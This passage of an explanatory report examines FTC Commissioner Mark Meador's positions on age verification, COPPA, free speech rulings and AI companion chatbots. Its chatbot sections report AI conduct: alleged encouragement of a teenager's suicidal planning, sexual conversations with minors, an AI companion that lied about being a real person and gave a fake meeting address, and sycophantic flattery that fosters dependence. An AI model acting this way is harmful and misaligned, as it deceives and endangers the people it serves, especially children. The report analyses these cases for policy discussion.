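Meador called third-party checks "elegant" and "secure", and behavioral checks one of the best uses for AI. Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, was more cautious at the same workshop. In *Closing Remarks for Federal Trade Commission’s Workshop on Age Verification Technologies*, Mufarrige (2026) said that panelists had raised important issues about accuracy, privacy and how easily users can get around the checks, and he asked for more research. Meador didn't mention circumvention, although a child can borrow an older sibling's ID or use a virtual private network to appear to be in another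 state.

### The burden on adults

Some critics complain that adults won't be able to download even a calculator app without an onerous age check. Meador replied that the process doesn't have to be cumbersome or invasive.

The calculator example is fairer than Meador made it sound, because the Texas law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The law wasn't in force when he spoke, because a district court had ruled it unconstitutional the month before. But a federal appeals panel let it take effect in June 2026, and on July 6 Justice Samuel Alito declined to block it, ABC News reported. An adult may have to pass only one check for each app store account, which would be a small burden and would mostly support Meador's view. The burden would be heavier for people who have no ID or whose age the software gets wrong.

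### Who keeps the IDs

On privacy, Meador says users of the new systems needn't give their data to a company they might not trust, because a third party keeps it secure. But they still have to give it to the third party, which the platform usually chooses.

In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had breached one of its outside contractors. According to Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025), the exposed data included government photo IDs from users who had appealed decisions about their age. Discord said about 70,000 users were affected. These users were in much the same position as the 45,000 adults in the example above, who would have to prove their age after a model got it wrong. So behavioral checks don't eliminate ID checks, and a high error rate exposes more IDs to theft.

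A much larger breach followed in 2026 at IDScan, a Louisiana company whose customers, such as entertainment venues and cannabis shops, scan IDs at the door. The company confirmed the theft of at least 13 to 15 million driver's licenses, according to Whittaker (2026) in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. The number could be far higher, since Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that a criminal marketplace was advertising more than 153 million scans.

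IDScan's breach involved in-person checks, so it is only indirect evidence about social media. But it weakens Meador's comparison with the liquor store, because even a check at the counter may now leave a copy of the ID in a database.

Better design can reduce the risk. The European Union has introduced an app that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a website confirm that a user is old enough without learning anything else. However, users have to set up the app with an official ID or something similar (Kolas, 2026, *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*), so hackers can still attack that step. Deleting the data probably matters more, since nobody can steal an ID that the verifier no longer has. Louisiana's age check law for pornography requires companies to delete the data as soon as a check is complete, and more than 20 states have passed versions of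 that law, according to Wiley Connect's *FTC Reviews Its Approach to Kids’ Online Activity*.

Behavioral checks raise a different privacy problem, because a platform that infers age from behavior has to study how all its users browse, including children. In the same speech, Meador himself attacked technology companies for studying children to find out what keeps them hooked, and for harvesting and monetizing their data.

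He could reply that the platforms already have this information, and that using it to identify children might reduce the harvesting. Once a platform knows that a user is 11, it needs a parent's consent under COPPA before collecting more data. That defense is reasonable for children under 13, but limiting what platforms may do with teenagers' data would require another law, and Meador proposed no such limit in his speech.

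### What the FTC did next

COPPA obstructed some age checks. A company may need a child's photo or ID to learn that a user is a child, but the law requires a parent's consent before the company collects it. Ferguson told the January workshop that the agency should "push COPPA as far as we legally can to protect kids", according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Throws Its Weight Behind Age-Verification at Public Workshop*.

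In February 2026 the agency promised not to enforce the consent requirement against companies that collect personal information solely to determine age. The FTC announced that the vote was 2–0, so Meador supported it. The promise covers services for a general or mixed audience, but not those aimed primarily at children. To qualify under the FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement, a company must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly, keep it secure and tell parents and children what it collects. It must also take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be accurate, and get written assurances from any verifier it uses.

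These conditions cover much of what Meador's speech left out, but they are weaker than a law. A company that breaks them loses the promised leniency and faces the ordinary COPPA rules again. The statement binds only the FTC, but state attorneys general can also enforce COPPA.

The policy also covers tools that infer age from behavior, but its conditions fit these tools badly because they apply to information that a company collects for age verification. A platform that recorded a child's browsing to recommend videos could argue that it doesn't have to delete the record after using it to estimate the child's age. The FTC said it would review the COPPA Rule to deal with age checks, which would be a good opportunity to close this gap, but it doesn't seem to have proposed any changes yet.

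### Free speech

Meador told the workshop that restricting children's access to certain products "is not a violation of anybody's free speech rights". That is true of cigarettes and bourbon, but the First Amendment protects games and films, and the limits on them that he remembers from his youth were not laws. The industries rate their own products, and shops and cinemas choose to enforce the ratings.

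California tried to impose such a limit by banning the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 7 to 2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It held that the state can't invent a new category of speech to keep from children, and that California's studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, also doubted that the law helped parents, since some don't mind their children buying such games. He cited the FTC's own finding that the industry's voluntary system was working well. One of Meador's main examples of an accepted age limit is therefore one the government may not impose.

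Pornography has been easier to regulate. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Minors have no right to see such material, so the Court treated the effect on adults as incidental and applied a more lenient test than in *Brown*. That test requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

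*Paxton* supports Meador's position by establishing that an age check doesn't automatically violate adults' rights. But it doesn't settle the question for social media, because most posts there are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. A law that keeps teenagers off Instagram also keeps them from news, political arguments and their friends' photos.

Appeals courts have nonetheless moved toward his position since he spoke. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, whose law bars some platforms from giving accounts to under-16s without a parent's permission. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, Masnick and Gellis complain that the court relied on horror stories and ignored evidence that the issue is more complicated. They had warned that *Paxton* would not stay limited to pornography.

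Georgia won in the Eleventh Circuit in October, but on narrower grounds. NetChoice, a technology trade group, had asked for a ruling against the law as a whole. To get one, it had to show that the law had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Reason reported that the judges held that NetChoice hadn't provided enough evidence to make the comparison, and noted that it hadn't even listed all of its members that the law covers. The decision leaves the law standing without settling whether it would survive a better-prepared challenge.

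The Supreme Court may soon have to choose between its two precedents. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice plans to ask the Court to review the Ohio law, which the group says "restricts access to massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech".

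## What does Meador say about AI chatbots and other generative AI?

Meador believes AI chatbots may endanger children in ways that social media doesn't, but he wants the FTC to police them with the consumer protection law it already has. He gave both views in a two-page statement on September 11, 2025, when the Commission opened its study of AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend, partner or confidant. His view of the law is better supported than his view of how common the danger is. State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI on much the same theory, while the FTC has concentrated on its study.

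### What alarmed him

His *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit over his death alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his suicide, and Meador repeats these claims as allegations. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing in court that Raine got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, and a chatbot that sometimes urged a boy to seek help and sometimes encouraged his suicidal thoughts would still be a dangerous product.

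Meador also cites newspaper reports that several companies' chatbots had sexual conversations with minors. His strongest evidence is a set of internal Meta guidelines, leaked to Reuters, that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's employees wrote these rules, so the permission was not the result of unpredictable model behavior. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

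Meador's evidence on how often chatbots do harm is thin. He writes that Raine's case "is not an outlier" and cites two articles. One concerns a 14-year-old who died after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. The other concerns an adult who was testing a chatbot on an app called Nomi and had no intention of hurting himself.

The next month, OpenAI published a more useful figure, estimating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people of all ages. The estimate doesn't measure how often the chatbot made things worse.

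### A new danger under an old law

Meador concludes that a chatbot that encourages sexual abuse or physical harm is a threat "of a wholly new order". He contrasts such chatbots with familiar platforms, which he says have "known risks" and offer parental controls. He had been harsher on those platforms in June, when he accused them of hiding their risks and of advertising parental controls to reassure Washington.

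Meador could have given a better reason for calling the threat new. On social media, another person usually writes the harmful message, whereas a chatbot company runs the system that writes it, in private, for one child at any hour. This difference may also matter in court. Wyden and Cox, who wrote Section 230, reject Meador's view that it leaves recommendations unprotected, but they have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI writes.

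Meador justifies an FTC study by quoting the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. A language model calculates its answers from billions of numbers set during training, so there is usually no single instruction an investigator could point to. But the plan's passage mainly concerns military uses, and Meador's quotation leaves out the words "defense, national security". An FTC study is also unlikely to solve this scientific problem, but it can show what companies tested, what they learned and what they did about it, which is what the agency needs for a case.

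The statement then calls chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law. This is compatible with his talk of a new kind of threat, since cars were also a new danger and courts applied ordinary negligence law to their makers. A deception case would depend on the company's promises and its own test results, so the FTC wouldn't have to explain how the model works. If the company can't predict what its chatbot will tell a child, it has, if anything, less excuse for calling the chatbot safe.

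The two claims are harder to reconcile on remedies. A court can order a company to stop making a false promise. But training can only make dangerous answers rarer, and nobody can check every possible conversation, so an order that a model never encourage self-harm might be impossible to obey. The FTC would probably have to demand testing, age limits and alerts to parents instead. Such an order would start to look like the detailed settlements that Cruz complained about.

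Meador returned to the subject five days later in his speech to the advertising industry. He said families should be able to trust that technology serves their children's good, and he called this the basic logic of products liability law. That law makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, but injured people, not the FTC, enforce it in court. In May 2025 a federal judge partly applied it to chatbots when she let the mother of the 14-year-old sue Character.AI's maker over defects in the app's design, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. Meador therefore faces the same dispute over design and content with AI as he did with social media.

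### What the FTC asked

The FTC announced that it had voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The list does not include the maker of Nomi, although Meador cites that app as evidence.

The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, design and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents, how they enforce their age limits and what they do with the personal information in conversations. The question about money is probably the most important for Meador. If companion apps earn more the longer a child talks to them, his criticism of the attention economy also applies to them.

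Melissa Holyoak, the third commissioner at the time, also wrote separately, with a different emphasis. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) starts with the economic promise of AI and stresses that chatbots can be useful. She had been calling for such a study, and she wanted figures on how long each age group uses companions, which characters are most popular and how common sexual conversations with minors are. Those figures would fill the main gap in Meador's argument. Unlike Holyoak, Meador also discussed enforcement, writing that the Commission "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations showed a violation.

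Ferguson said in June 2026 that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year", according to MLex (2026). Such studies usually take about five years, he said, and the agency picked only a few companies so it could finish before the industry changed beyond recognition. But OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, so what it told the FTC about its earlier protections may already be out of date.

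Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to widen its study to include the effects on older people. They cited a man who had had a stroke, whose AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person, then gave him a fake address where they could meet. That would be a more straightforward deception case than most of the examples involving children.

### Agreeable friends and fake pictures

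In the September speech, Meador also objected to chatbot companions that cause no obvious injury. He worried about children who form parasocial relationships with chatbots, meaning bonds that the chatbots can't return. He said a chatbot offers "automated opinion reinforcement", while real friends will tell a child something unwelcome.

Meador overstated this, since chatbots do sometimes contradict people, but they do tend to agree with users. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that giving more weight to users' ratings had contributed to the problem.

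There is less evidence that chatbots are replacing friends. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions. A minority may be withdrawing from other people, though a single survey can't show whether chatbots are the reason.

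Meador has a stronger case on deepfakes, realistic fake images that AI can now produce from an ordinary photo. He pointed out that a child who makes all the right choices can still become the victim of a sexual deepfake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of minors or of adults who haven't consented, including AI fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC has enforced that duty since May 2026, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

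At the April 2026 hearing, Meador told Sen. Amy Klobuchar, one of the law's sponsors, that enforcing it was a high priority, and he spoke of his fears for his own children. Like COPPA, the law sets a clear duty and lets the agency seek penalties from companies that breach it, which avoids the gap in Section 13(b).

But Meador was too optimistic when he said the FTC would enforce the law "to end this plague". The law punishes people who publish the images, but it doesn't ban the apps that make them. It also gives platforms 48 hours to take the images down, and a picture can spread around a school long before then. Civil liberties groups worry instead that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe, because the law has no penalty for false takedown requests.

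### No rules in advance

Meador told MLex in November 2025 that the potential harm to children from chatbots was "particularly acute" (Miller and Kowarski, 2025, *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*). In the same interview, he said the FTC should "avoid any kind of ex ante regulation of an entire industry", meaning rules imposed before anyone has broken the law.

In March 2026, Meador said he would judge deception involving AI-generated content mainly by what a reasonable user expects and what the company promised at the outset, Duball reported. He expected the FTC to act first on AI scams. He also said the agency would inevitably look at a platform's design when assessing risks to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Will Weigh Product Design In Kids Safety, Commissioner Says* (2026).

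In the most quoted remark on AI from the April hearing, Ferguson said the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" and bet that Meador agreed with him. Lima-Strong's transcript records no reply from Meador, though Meador's earlier comments suggest that he did agree.

When Sen. Andy Kim asked what powers the FTC lacked for protecting children from chatbots, Meador said it was "difficult to state categorically what all the gaps might be" and that the study would help identify them. This was a missed opportunity. One gap was already obvious, because COPPA stops at 13 and Adam Raine was 16. Meador had also come to the hearing with a specific request about refunds, so he could have made one about chatbots.

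Meador and Ferguson may differ on how long to wait before bringing a case. Ferguson told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." Meador hasn't publicly said that learning about the market must come first, but for now he can't bring a case without Ferguson's vote.

The drawback of Meador's caution about rules is that the FTC often learns of a danger from press reports and lawsuits, after a child has been hurt, even though it can sue over conduct that is merely likely to cause injury. A testing requirement might catch some failures earlier. But a rule written around the chatbots of 2025 would probably fit today's poorly, and Meador has a reasonable case for relying on general law in an industry that changes this fast.

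### Cat videos in Palo Alto

Meador also discussed AI in his *Keynote Address* (2026) at an antitrust conference in Palo Alto on January 15. He said Washington treats all regulation as good and Silicon Valley treats all innovation as good, and that both should be more selective. The internet had made university courses available to anyone, but he complained that people mostly use it for "watching a new kind of TV" in six-second pieces.

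Meador thinks AI could go the same way. It might cure cancer, or it might produce "endless carousels of slop" (an insult for cheap AI-generated content) that deaden the imagination and "stunt childhood development". He offered no evidence that slop stunts children's development, and this claim is weaker than his warnings about self-harm or sexual conversations.

He saw competition as the remedy and was particularly concerned about "acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and key staff without buying the startup. These deals may eliminate a potential rival, and the large company may avoid giving the advance notice that the law requires for large mergers. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in 2024, hiring its founders and licensing its technology. Stopping such deals could keep more AI companies independent, but it wouldn't make their chatbots safer for children.

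Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, who heard the speech, accuses Meador in Techdirt's *Can You Trust Mark Meador?* of wanting a "moral-welfare standard", under which the FTC would push markets to supply what people ought to want. He also calls Meador "two-faced" for sounding mild in California when he had earlier, in Washington, compared social media to tobacco.

Barthold is partly right about the moralizing. Meador plainly thinks that adults shouldn't spend their evenings on short videos, and it is hard to see why that is the FTC's business. But he didn't propose that the agency act on this view. His test in *America First Antitrust* was whether people's choices are free and informed. An adult who happily watches AI cat videos all evening is making such a choice, unless the app has manipulated or deceived him. Barthold's objection is weaker still for children, since nearly everyone accepts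 that adults should make some choices for them.

The charge that Meador changed his tone is also only partly right. In Palo Alto he mentioned neither tobacco nor the suicides he had written about in September. But he told a Silicon Valley audience that its industry had stagnated, and he mocked recent products from Google, Apple and Microsoft by name. Less than two weeks later, at the age verification workshop in Washington, he attacked technology companies for experimenting on children, a criticism Hughes (2026) put in the headline of *Big Tech shouldn't experiment on children for profit, US FTC's Meador says*. His policy didn't change. In March he applied the same antitrust principles to AI and raised acqui-hires again.

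Barthold's best point is about politics. Meador told the conference that the FTC doesn't follow "the political winds", yet courts had blocked its investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group, on the ground that the investigation was retaliation for protected speech. Meador also believes that the president has the power to fire him at will. A chatbot company that the FTC sues could use this record to argue that the case is political, even if the evidence against the company is good.

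### The states go first

Other lawmakers and officials have been less patient. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had enacted specific rules for minors, according to MLex. California was the first to require specific safety protocols, according to DLA Piper (2025). The state's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, though committee members expect it to be hard to pass.

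Critics of these bills share some of Meador's instincts. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Unlike Meador, it opposes bans and age verification. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a federal bill on grounds that Meador should take seriously, since he said in September that "no two kids are the same".

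Special laws also give companies something to lobby over. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Meador has warned about dominant firms writing the rules for their own industries. The risk of such lobbying may be the best practical argument for his approach, because a general ban on deception has no definition of "companion chatbot" for lobbyists to narrow.

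The states are now testing that approach in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight mainly accuse the company of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also allege that its models flatter users and imitate emotion to make users dependent, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that Texas followed on October 23.

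OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that its protections for young users go further than those of many competitors, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states still have to prove their claims, and Ferguson has warned against assuming that the FTC Act would produce the same result as state law. But the states are using the kind of law Meador recommends, and they sued without waiting for his agency's report. They are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports.
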